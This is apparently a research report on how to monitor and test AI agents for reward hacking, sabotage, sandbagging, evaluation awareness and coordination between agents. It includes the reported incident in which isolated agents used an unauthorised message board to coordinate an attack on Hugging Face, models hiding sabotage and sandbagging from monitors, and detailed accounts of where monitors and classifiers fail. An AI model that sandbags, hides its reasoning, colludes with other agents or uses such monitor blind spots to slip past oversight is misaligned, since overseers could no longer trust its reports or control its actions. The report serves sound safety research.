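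The reruns didn't always reproduce the misbehaviour, and OpenAI gives no detection or false-alarm rates. One of the misses it considered minor was a command that timed out but would otherwise have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. OpenAI has seen no serious attempts to bypass the safeguards since it restored limited access, but it had also changed the model's training, so the monitor may not be the only reason.

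### Records across many agents

Even a complete trajectory covers only one agent. If one agent saves a password in a shared file and another later logs in with that password, the first trajectory contains an ordinary note and the second contains a valid login. To see that one agent helped the other, a monitor has to connect the two trajectories through the file and when each agent used it.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation of the incident that August. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Investigators have to compare many agents' records to establish facts like these, because no single agent's record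 could show how many others took part.

A single agent's reasoning can still give an early warning. In 43% of a sample of Sol's reasoning on similar problems, OpenAI later found speculation about other agents and the possibility of contacting them. Astra's reasoning contained such speculation in less than 4% of cases, and Astra arguably tried to make contact in 0.2%. These rates cover only what the models wrote, so Astra's shorter reasoning could explain part of the difference.

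Another test recorded what each model did during a browsing task when it encountered a simulated message board containing instructions to misbehave. Sol interacted with the board in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%. Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions.

The board's messages were written in advance, so this test measured how one agent responds to a message, not how a group of real agents behaves. OpenAI also notes that none of its measurements cover contact between agents working for the same user within the same software, although it has seen such contact in internal testing.

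Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI thinks its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the Hugging Face activity if it had been running. That is plausible because Sol often wrote about contacting other agents, but it assumes that the agents would have kept writing as openly under monitoring.

### The signals side by side

The table applies the earlier covering method to the six states. An entry of "unknown" means the signal might or might not reveal the state.

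| State | Actions and outputs | Chain of thought | Activations | Whole trajectory | Records across agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Can cause false alarms: a monitor flagged some of Sol's attempts that weren't hacks (OpenAI) | Often revealing, but less so when reasoning is short (Guan and colleagues) | Some studies have tracked it (Gao) | Generally the best view across many kinds of test (Guan and colleagues) | Unknown |
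| Sabotage | Often revealing if the action is highly destructive (OpenAI) | Astra could often hide it (OpenAI) | Unknown | Rarely missed in tests (OpenAI) | Unknown |
| Sandbagging | Hard to tell from inability (OpenAI) | Astra could hide it when told to (OpenAI) | Unknown | Almost always missed when Astra hid it (OpenAI) | Unknown |
| Evaluation awareness | Unknown | Reveals only what the model writes (OpenAI) | Unknown | Unknown beyond what the model writes | Unknown |
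| Forbidden result from permitted steps | Checks on single actions can miss it (OpenAI) | The model stated its purpose in one case (OpenAI) | Unknown | Safeguards with a trajectory monitor caught more in reruns (OpenAI) | Unknown |
| Coordination between agents | Shows contact with a message board (OpenAI) | Sol often wrote about possible contact (OpenAI) | Unknown | Unknown | Revealed the shared board and joint attack (METR) |

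The entries come from different models and tests, so they don't support a single ranking of the signals, but they do show which signals to combine for a particular problem. For example, a monitor for sabotage should see actions as well as reasoning, and a monitor for coordination needs records from more than one agent.

OpenAI tested two monitors on Astra's hidden sandbagging, one that read only the reasoning and one that read the full record, and neither caught much of it. A probe might distinguish a model that can't answer from one that won't, but so might a test that changes the conditions under which the model answers.

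## Changing the input to separate states that look alike

A working valve that is closed and a valve that has jammed shut both show zero flow. Flow readings alone can't distinguish them, however long they are recorded, until someone commands the valve to open, because water then flows only if the valve works. The earlier tests of passive observability take a system's inputs as given. Someone who can choose the inputs may be able to make two states respond differently, even if every signal was the same in both until then.

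Doctors could do this with a sedated patient on extra oxygen by turning the oxygen off, which would make the oximeter a useful gauge of breathing again. But a patient who is breathing too little would then become short of oxygen, which is a good reason to use a capnograph instead.

### Moore's experiments

In 1956 Edward Moore studied what someone can learn about a machine by giving it inputs and recording its outputs. His machines have a finite number of states, each with a fixed output. The current state and the input determine the next state. The tester knows these rules but not the machine's starting state.

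*Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) gives an example of a machine with three states, s, p and q. We can picture it as a box with a lamp that is on only in state q. Pressing a button moves the machine from s to p, from p to q, or from q back to s.

| Starting state | Lamp before the press | Lamp after one press |
|---|---|---|
| s | Off | Off |
| p | Off | On |
| q | On | Off |

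Until someone presses the button, s and p are a confused pair. One press gives a different record for each starting state, so it is a *distinguishing sequence* of length one. *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (2019) calls such a sequence *preset* if the tester fixes all the inputs in advance, and *adaptive* if the tester chooses them one at a time.

Yannakakis writes in *Testing, Optimization, and Games* that if an adaptive test can reveal the starting state of a machine with n states, the number of inputs it needs grows no faster than n². A preset sequence that does the same can be exponentially long.

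### When the test destroys the evidence

Some machines have no distinguishing sequence of either kind. Svozil describes one in *Computational universes* that works like a guessing game. It starts in state 1, 2 or 3, and the tester enters one of those numbers. The machine outputs whether the guess was right, then moves to the state the tester named.

| Starting state | Tester enters 1 | Tester enters 2 | Tester enters 3 |
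|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Each pair of states in this table has an input that separates it. But if the tester enters 1 and the machine reports "wrong", the machine started in either state 2 or state 3 and is now in state 1, so no later input can show where it started. If the three starting states are equally likely, the best possible tester identifies the right one only two thirds of the time.

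Moore used a different machine to prove that this can happen. As *Inexhaustible uncertainty* states his theorem, some machines have, for every pair of states, an experiment that distinguishes them, but no single experiment that reveals the starting state. The covering method from earlier in the report would give the wrong answer for such a machine because it assumes that using one signal doesn't spoil the others.

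A tester who only needs to know the machine's current state has an easier task. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) defines a *homing sequence* as one whose outputs reveal the machine's final state. Every machine without duplicate states has a reasonably short one. In the guessing game, any single input works, since entering 1, for example, always leaves the machine in state 1. Knowing the current state is enough to use the machine, but it doesn't help someone investigate what happened earlier.

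The tester can also solve the problem with two copies of the guessing machine in the same starting state, by entering 1 in one and 2 in the other. If both guesses are wrong, the machines started in state 3. Svozil notes that Moore treated this case separately, because the tester can discard a used copy and take a fresh one.

These results all assume that the tester knows the machine's rules. Yannakakis compares testing a machine with unknown rules to opening a combination lock. A lock with five states and ten possible digits at each step can take 10,000 attempts, and until someone enters the right combination, it behaves like a lock that never opens. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (2012) quotes a second theorem of Moore's, that for any experiment on a machine, other machines exist that would have given the same results but differ from the real one in some further experiment.

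### What a test signal costs

Engineers call the valve test *active fault diagnosis*. *Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems* (2017) explains that the engineer adds an input only to reveal faults, and usually wants it to disturb the system's useful output as little as possible. A weaker input disturbs the output less, but its effect is harder to detect in the readings.

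Suppose a valve passes 100 litres a minute when fully open, and the flow meter takes one reading a minute with a normally distributed error of about 1 litre a minute. An engineer wants to know whether the valve has jammed but doesn't want to flood the tank below it. We assume flow is proportional to how far the valve opens, and the engineer sets the cut-off halfway between the readings expected from a jammed valve and a working one.

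| Test | Chance of a wrong conclusion | Water released if the valve works |
|---|---|---|
| Open 2% for one minute | 16% | 2 litres |
| Open 5% for one minute | 0.6% | 5 litres |
| Open 2% for seven minutes and average the readings | 0.4% | 14 litres |

The gentlest test releases the least water but is often wrong. Repeating it until it is about as reliable as the 5% test releases nearly three times as much water as the 5% test does. If the tank can tolerate a brief flow of 5 litres a minute, the 5% test is better.

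A small test can also miss a fault that appears only under a larger movement. A valve might move freely to 5% open and then jam at 30%. The engineer therefore has to design the signal for a specific list of faults.

### A model that can't and a model that won't

A language model that scores 30% on a test of hacking skills may lack those skills or may be sandbagging. OpenAI's monitors caught little of GPT-6 Astra's hidden sandbagging, so evaluators have tried altering the model or its situation to see whether the score changes. The table lists the response each method relies on.

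| Change | Model that can't do the task | Model that won't |
|---|---|---|
| Train it on a correct example | Improves little | Improves a lot |
| Add random noise to its weights, the numbers it learned in training | Gets worse | May improve |
| Give it a reason to score well instead of badly | Stays about the same | Improves |

Evaluators who hold a model's weights can restart an identical copy for each test, which Moore's tester often couldn't do. Noise or training in one test then doesn't affect the next, as long as the evaluators also reset anything the model has saved elsewhere, such as notes in a shared file.

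Sometimes the original answers are enough to tell two states apart. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows an idea from psychologists who test whether patients are faking memory loss. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right. Guessing would produce a score of 10 less than once in a thousand attempts, so a patient who scores 10 probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

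This sign did not appear when researchers told small models to underperform. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B mostly chose options by their position. A model that always picks the third option scores about 25% without avoiding any answers. Shuffling the options exposes this habit, because the model keeps choosing the same position whichever answer is there. But a weak model may also favour one position, and a more skilful sandbagger could spread its wrong answers naturally. Astra's deliberately lowered score was still far above chance, so this kind of test would not have detected it.

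### The auditing game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested several methods against people trying to defeat them. A red team at the UK's AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers without training the models, and another 80 with training allowed.

The two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, were *password-locked*, meaning that the red team trained them to imitate a much weaker model unless the input contained a certain trigger. The trigger let the red team check that the full ability was still there. Oak did badly on hacking challenges when the descriptions of its tools were indented with the usual four spaces, and did better when they were indented with two. Such a model can look incapable until someone happens to try the right input.

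The blue team gave each model an overall probability of sandbagging:

| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of a weak model | 95% | 95% |

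The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities, because the rules required a probability of at least 90% to count as catching a sandbagger. But the team also made real mistakes. It found Yew's behaviour suspicious, even though Yew was the same weak model it was using as its trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing.

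Most of the first-phase errors came from reading transcripts and changing the prompt. The team expected unusual prompts to help a sandbagger more than an honest model, but apparently random prompts, including Bible verses, could raise the scores of harmless models at least as much. Activation probes did better, giving Cedar high deception scores on many tasks, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

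### What one correct example reveals

In the second phase, the blue team trained models many times on a single correct solution written by a stronger model and kept the version with the best test score. This raised Cedar's scores above those it got with its password, with larger improvements on tasks where it had been sandbagging more.

Oak escaped because the team ran out of time to train it on a hacking challenge. Training on other tasks did not change Oak's hacking score, because Oak sandbagged only on hacking. The team took the unchanged score as a sign of honesty and became less suspicious.

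After the game, the researchers found that training Oak on one hacking challenge would have raised its score by 35 percentage points. Its password raised the score by only 13 points, so a large part of the gain from training must have come from something other than undoing the password lock. One example can teach a model how to use its tools or format its answers, which also helps honest models.

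Baobab gained 10 points on hard science questions, and the trusted reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning questions. The game's rules counted a model as a sandbagger if its password raised a score by at least 10 points. An evaluator therefore couldn't reliably use the size of the improvement to tell Baobab from a sandbagger that barely met this threshold. Tic-tac-toe was even less informative because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the example.

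Taylor and colleagues recommend using this kind of training to remove sandbagging, whether or not anyone can detect it. That makes sense if the decision depends only on what the model can do. A laboratory deciding how carefully to guard a model needs to know the model's score after training, and may not need to know why the score was low before. Someone deciding whether to let the model work unsupervised does need to know why, and the method produces too many false alarms for that decision.

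The game may also have made training look more effective than it is. A password lock may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model has worked out for itself, and both sandbaggers came from the same base model. For tasks without good examples to copy, laboratories may have to use reinforcement learning, which can only reward successes that the model produces. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that models specially trained to underperform can resist reinforcement learning as well.

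### Noise and changed incentives

Random noise in a model's weights normally makes it worse. If the model is holding back, though, noise may disrupt the holding back before it destroys the underlying skill. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested this by gradually increasing the noise, with five random patterns for each model. They then calculated:

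improvement ratio = best accuracy at any noise level ÷ accuracy without noise

The ratio can't fall below 1, because the range of noise levels includes zero. The table shows some of their results:

| Model and test | Ratio when trying | Ratio when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral 7B, hazardous knowledge | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Phi-3 Medium, school science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
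| DeepSeek 7B with a password lock, school mathematics | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large with changed incentives, school mathematics | 1.08 | 1.52 |

A large relative increase in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that noise recovered much of a model's skill. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so Phi-3 Medium must have started below 10%. On four-option questions, noise that only made its answers random would raise its accuracy to about 25%. That increase would still suggest that the model had been avoiding correct answers, but only accuracy above 25% would show how much of its skill the noise had recovered.

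In the experiment behind the last row, Mistral Large was instructed to do its best, rather than to fail. But its files included a developer's note that said it would not be deployed if it did too well on a mathematics test. In the control version, the note said it would not be deployed if it did *badly*. The model underperformed with the first note, and noise restored its full performance.

Changing the note tests for sandbagging, because a model that can't do the mathematics should score about the same with either note. But an unchanged score is weak evidence of honesty, because the model may have no goal that depends on deployment or may not treat the note as true.

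Noise worked much less well on the models from the auditing game. Taylor and colleagues found an average ratio of 1.09 on tasks where Cedar and Oak sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well, and the ratios for the two groups overlapped heavily. This may be partly because the models imitated a weaker but competent model, and the same gain produces a smaller ratio when the starting score is higher. Going from 5% to 25% gives a ratio of 5, but going from 60% to 80% gives only 1.33.

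### Switching off selected parts

Noise disturbs the whole model. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) instead switched off a small share of the model's *attention heads*, the components that move information between words in the text. They recorded the heads' activity while four models answered 400 questions, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. They then grouped heads whose activity tended to vary together.

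When a model sandbagged, the heads in each group had fewer strong connections to each other, across all four models and all four methods of forming groups. The drop was small, between 0.31 and 1.66 percentage points of all possible connections. But rewording the honest instructions changed the figure by at most 0.24 points, so different wording alone doesn't explain the drop.

The researchers switched off the heads that had lost the most connections, and the sandbagging models' scores rose. To test whether the choice of heads mattered, they also switched off random heads, random heads from the same layers, and random heads with similar numbers of connections. In every comparison, switching off the selected heads recovered more ability than switching off random ones did on average. Honest accuracy fell by at most 1.25 points, so the method did little damage to the skills being measured.

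These controls are a good answer to the objection that any damage to a model might change its score. But choosing the heads requires examples of the same model answering honestly and sandbagging, and an auditor who suspects sandbagging doesn't know which examples are which. The auditor could tell the model to sandbag and use those examples, but following that instruction may involve different heads than sandbagging without being told to.

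### Hiding the signs of a test

Evaluation awareness creates a similar problem. A model that behaves well in a test may behave well everywhere, or only when it recognises a test, and it doesn't always write down that it has recognised one. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which cites a 2026 Anthropic report, an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

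Researchers can try to make a model stop treating a situation as a test, for example by telling it that it isn't one, and see whether its behaviour changes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model that outputs a particular marker more often when a prompt presents the situation as a test, so researchers can check whether an intervention worked. Telling the model that the situation was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be tested.

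Another way is *activation steering*. If h is the model's internal state at some layer and v is a direction associated with an idea such as "this is a test", researchers replace h with

h + λv

where λ sets the strength. A negative λ suppresses the idea and a positive one strengthens it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work by Hua and colleagues in which changing activations made a model behave more as it would in deployment. On the model with the marker, however, steering worked less well than a plain statement in the prompt.

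*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used a related form of suppression on a test of self-preservation. If a model were hiding self-preservation because it recognised the test, suppressing that recognition should have raised its score. The score for Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B hardly changed. When the researchers strengthened the recognition instead, the score fell from 56.7% to 39.9%, and the share of responses with words about being tested rose from 0.8% to 5.2%.

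The unchanged score is mildly reassuring. Such words appeared in only 0.8% of responses, so there may have been little awareness to suppress, unless the model recognised the test without writing about it. The drop in the other direction is less reassuring because it suggests the model would show less self-preservation if it noticed a test. The researchers couldn't steer Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek-R1, so they couldn't run this check on either.

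### Does steering change only the awareness of a test?

Steering a model along an internal direction may change more than the trait the direction is named after. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered GPT-OSS-20B with features related to scheming and with features related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Both increased evaluation awareness by a similar amount. Steering away from evaluation awareness might therefore also make a model less sycophantic, and a change in behaviour could come from the reduced awareness or the reduced sycophancy. Strong steering can also push the internal state so far from normal that the model produces random text.

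Researchers can reduce this problem by also steering with other directions at the same strength. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tests normally, 9% when researchers suppress its awareness of being tested, and 8% when they steer in random directions. Suppressing awareness then explains only about one percentage point of the increase, and the rest probably comes from disturbing the model. Without the random comparison, the rise to 9% would look like strong evidence that the model had been behaving well because it was being tested. Random directions may be too easy a comparison, so researchers should also try meaningful ones, such as a direction for sycophancy.

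The model may also recognise the test despite the intervention. A prompt that says "this is not an evaluation" would be odd in real use, so a capable model could take it as a sign of a test. Training has the same weakness. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model could perform well when it detects training and keep sandbagging elsewhere. Good performance in training would still reveal the model's ability on that task, but, as Oak's escape showed, evaluators would have to train it separately on every ability that worried them.

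A test may not need to remove everything that makes a model suspect it is being tested, as long as real use would raise the same suspicions. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses records of real deployments to separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If a strange request makes a model suspect a test in both testing and real use, its behaviour in the test is still a fair guide to its behaviour in use. If only the test environment raises suspicion, for example because an account has no history, the evaluator can fix the environment without changing the model's activations.

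## Building a combined monitor for AI systems and measuring what it misses

Imagine a company whose AI agents fix bugs and answer support tickets, with access to customer records. It wants to know when an agent leaks records, sabotages code or cheats on a task. Before building anything, it can write down which states call for different responses and where they look alike:

| States to tell apart | Where they look alike | What could separate them |
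|---|---|---|
| An authorised export of records / a leak | The command that copies the file | The whole trajectory, including the request and the destination |
| A faulty test removed / a good test removed to hide a bug | The change to the code | The agent's reasoning, or running the old test again |
| A note for a colleague / a password left for another agent | One agent's trajectory | The records of both agents |
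| An agent that can't find a flaw / one that won't report it | Possibly everything the agent writes | A change in conditions, such as training on a correct example |

The covering method from earlier then gives the cheapest set of channels that separates the pairs. The company still has to decide which cases each channel examines, how high a score should trigger an alarm, and how to find out what the channels miss.

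### States that someone can check

A team can measure what a monitor misses only if someone can verify which cases were bad. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, tested monitors on 7,500 agent runs in five simulated workplaces. In half of the runs, the agent had a secret second task, such as switching off a log. The researchers counted a run as bad only if a program confirmed that the agent had completed the secret task, so they didn't have to rely on labels from another model.

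About 49% of the runs with a secret task failed this check. The researchers left them out because they couldn't tell whether the agent had tried and failed or had ignored the instruction. Their results therefore don't cover failed attempts, which a company would also want to catch because an agent that fails to leak records once may succeed later.

Filtering examples can also hide a blind spot. If a team filters out unconvincing examples with a model similar to its monitor, that model will tend to remove the examples of bad behavior that the monitor would miss. Storf and colleagues faced this problem with practice examples written by language models. They gave the filter the agent's secret instructions, so it only had to confirm that the agent had followed them.

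### Does a monitor of actions need the reasoning?

Storf and colleagues showed their monitors only messages, tool calls and outputs, because an agent's reasoning may be missing or misleading. Adding the chain of thought improved detection when the agent revealed the secret task in its reasoning but left no matching evidence in its tool calls. A monitor that sees only actions can't separate those runs from honest ones, however good its instructions are.

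Gains from better instructions levelled off quickly. Choosing the best of 15 prompts worked about as well as much heavier optimisation, and edits that fixed one kind of error tended to cause another. The researchers suspect several causes, including the quality of their practice examples. The result therefore doesn't prove that the remaining errors need another channel, but it suggests that a team should try adding one before spending months on the prompt.

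More information can also make a monitor worse. *No One Monitor Fits All* compared five monitoring strategies across five monitor models and two kinds of agent task, and found that an agent's reasoning could mislead monitors about reward hacking. The best strategy on average was a "blind debate", in which other models argue about the case and the judge reads only their arguments.

Models differed widely around that average. The study measured performance by *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called AUC), the chance that a monitor scores a random bad case higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Blind debate raised GPT-4o's AUROC by 0.31, but GPT-5 did well without debate, by judging cases directly. The weaker GPT-4o-mini gained less from any strategy. All these models are now old, so a team should repeat the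 comparison with its own monitor instead of copying the winning strategy.

Monitoring a model's reasoning can also produce false alarms. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, added misleading hints to multiple-choice questions and had a monitor look for signs that the hint had influenced the answer. The monitor missed few influenced answers, but its "over-sensitivity" reached 54.7% for one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

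The 54.7% figure multiplies the share of all answers that the monitor flagged by the share that the hint left unchanged, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. If hints changed 20% of answers, a perfect monitor would flag only those and still score 16% (20% × 80%). Because the product is 54.7%, the monitor must have flagged at least that share of answers. Hints changed only about 20% to 27%, so at least half of its flags must have been wrong.

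A team can check whether reasoning helps by running its monitor twice on the same labelled cases, with and without the reasoning, and counting the mistakes only one version makes. If each version catches cases the other misses, running both may be worth the cost.

### Screening everything with a cheap monitor

A capable language model can read every exchange, but this may cost nearly as much as running the system it monitors. In *staged monitoring*, also called a cascade, a cheap monitor screens everything and passes doubtful cases to a more expensive one. If the first stage costs c₁ per case, the second costs c₂, and a share e of cases reaches the second stage, then:

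average cost per case = c₁ + e × c₂

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used this method to detect attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the first version, a small classifier passed about 10% of traffic to one roughly three times its size. With the larger classifier's compute set to 1, the average was 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43. The small classifier accounted for 77% of that because it processed all the traffic.

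The next version replaced the small classifier with an activation probe, which adds almost no computation. In Cunningham and colleagues' example with open models, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. If the probe's computation is treated as zero and it passes on 5.5% of traffic, the average computation is 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier 0.43. Anthropic reports the same reduction.

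In this version, the probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The final score weights the probe's score at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, which was fewer than one in 100 of those the classifier read.

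Anthropic also paid people to try to defeat each system. The table counts an attack as a serious breach if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

| System | Relative cost | Serious breaches | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
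| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving is clear, but there is only weak evidence that the last system is the hardest to defeat. At the first system's breach rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 breaches, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The attackers' questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests. Experts working outside the paid programme later found attacks that defeated the third system on every kind of question, although the programme had found no such attacks.

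The flag rate sets an upper bound on false alarms. Even if every flagged exchange was harmless, false alarms made up no more than 0.05% of exchanges. The flag rate doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the system missed.

### Why the probe and the classifier work well together

The two stages make partly different mistakes. On about 7,000 saved exchanges from earlier attacks, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though the two classifiers took more compute to run.

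Choosing the weights for each pair on the same exchanges used to test it makes the results look slightly too good. This probably matters little, because equal weights did almost as well for the probe and classifier. A more serious limitation is that the probe and classifier both learned from the same kind of artificial examples. If those examples left out some type of harmful request, both could miss it.

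A staged monitor also has a weakness that monitors joined by an OR rule don't. The second stage never sees a case that the first stage clears, so the whole system misses anything the first stage misses. If a probe forwards 95% of bad cases to a classifier that catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. If the probe forwards only 5% of one type of bad case, the system can't catch more than 5% of that type, even with a perfect classifier.

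The first threshold should therefore be low enough that many harmless cases reach the second stage. A team can also send a random 1% of the remaining cases to the second stage. This would give the team some chance of discovering what the probe misses. With Anthropic's figures, it would raise the share of cases that reach the classifier from 5.5% to about 6.4%.

### Passing on only the doubtful cases

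*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a different cascade for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The system accepts the probe's decision if the score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends a request to a language model only if its score is in between.

The table compares their chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that they instructed to classify the same requests:

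| Kind of request | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | False alarm | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short harmful requests | Miss | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests in very long inputs | Miss | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Harm that develops over a conversation | Miss | 26.3% | 13.5% |
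| Harmful requests disguised as stories | Miss | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe did better on very long inputs and harmless security questions, while Flash did better on conversations and stories. Sending only 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower overall error than using either one on every case. A cascade that cost about one fiftieth as much as Flash also had a lower error than Flash alone. Beyond a certain point, sending more cases to Flash made the results worse, presumably because its wrong answers replaced correct ones from the probe.

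The researchers warn that their error bars are wide, so more data could change the ranking of the methods. The ranking also depends on their choice to count a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as much as a missed attack. That weighting suits a service with millions of honest users but might not suit a laboratory worried about one disastrous leak.

A small design choice can create a blind spot. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole input missed 99% of harmful requests in very long inputs, because a few suspicious words hardly changed the average. Several probes that used the highest score instead missed none, but one of these flagged 82% of harmless long inputs, because a long text has many places where something could look suspicious.

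The chosen probe averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average. It missed 3.0% of harmful requests in long inputs and flagged 1.2% of harmless ones. Anthropic's probe also smooths its scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word can't trigger an alarm.

### A good ranking can make a poor alarm

Setting a threshold requires a score that varies. Storf and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge agent runs using different answer formats. They then measured the part of the AUROC that covers false-alarm rates up to 20%, scaled so that guessing scores 0.1 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Yes-or-no answers scored 0.27, the average of five such answers scored 0.50, and a single rating from 1 to 10 scored 0.91.

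A monitor with a high AUROC may still miss too many cases once a team sets a threshold. Gao combined visible text with activations to recognise high-stakes requests and to predict refusals, with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 respectively. With thresholds chosen for at most 5% false alarms, the monitors caught only 64.2% of the high-stakes requests and 71.9% of the refusals.

These figures are compatible because AUROC averages over every pair of bad and harmless cases. The detection rate depends on how many bad cases score above the most suspicious harmless ones. Suppose 70% of bad cases score higher than every harmless case, and the other 30% score higher than 85% of harmless cases. The AUROC is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.955. But a threshold that allows 5% false alarms lies above the second group, so the monitor catches only 70% of bad cases.

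Gao's thresholds were also stricter than they needed to be:

| Task | Limit on false alarms | Actual false alarms | Cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 5% | 0.7% | 64.2% |
| High-stakes requests | 10% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| Refusals | 5% | 2.4% | 71.9% |
| Refusals | 10% | 9.1% | 78.2% |

None of these results reached the 80% detection minimum that Gao had set for the project. For refusals, a looser 5% threshold on the activation probe alone would have raised detection only from 71.9% to 74.8%. Most of the shortfall there came from refusals that scored no higher than some harmless requests. About a fifth of the test requests had also appeared in the training data, but excluding them gave a similar result (70.7% caught, 2.1% false alarms).

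Choosing a monitor by AUROC can select the wrong one, because a monitor with a lower AUROC may catch more cases at the false-alarm rate that matters. In a further experiment, Gao trained the refusal probe to separate cases at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but with false alarms limited to 10%, it caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8% and raised fewer false alarms. The new training isn't a proven improvement, because Gao tried it after seeing the test results and a version for a 5% limit did much worse.

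### When the threshold moves to new cases

Gao's third task was to predict whether an agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate came from 100 harmless cases. On 75 new harmless cases, the activation monitor flagged 14 and the other two monitors flagged 15 each, or close to 20%. If the new cases had come from the same population as the old ones, the chance of 14 or more flags would have been about 0.2%, so the new cases probably differed in ways that affected the scores.

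One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 on this task but caught none of the 38 bad cases at the 5% threshold. The two figures measure slightly different things, because the AUROC treats each attempt separately, while each of the 38 cases groups up to ten attempts. But an operator who knew only the AUROC would have expected the probe to be a useful alarm.

Overall rates can also hide a problem in one part of a system. The text monitor's false-alarm rate at the 5% threshold was 2.7% across all tasks but 14.3% in tasks that used a simulated version of Slack.

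### Ten chances for a false alarm

A monitor often has several chances to raise an alarm during one task. If it has ten chances, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the errors are independent, about 40% of harmless tasks (1 − 0.95¹⁰) will set off at least one false alarm.

| Chances per task | Harmless tasks with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
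| 100 | 99.4% |

False alarms within one task are rarely independent. If each of a task's ten steps has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the same odd file name triggers every alarm, 5% of tasks are wrongly flagged. In the worst case, no two false alarms occur in the same task, and 50% of tasks are wrongly flagged. A team therefore can't work out from the rate per step alone how many tasks its staff will have to review.

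The team could reduce the false alarm rate per step to 0.5%, which would keep the rate per task near 5% if errors were independent. A better method is to record the highest score in each harmless task and set the threshold from those scores. This accounts for any dependence between steps, provided future tasks are similar.

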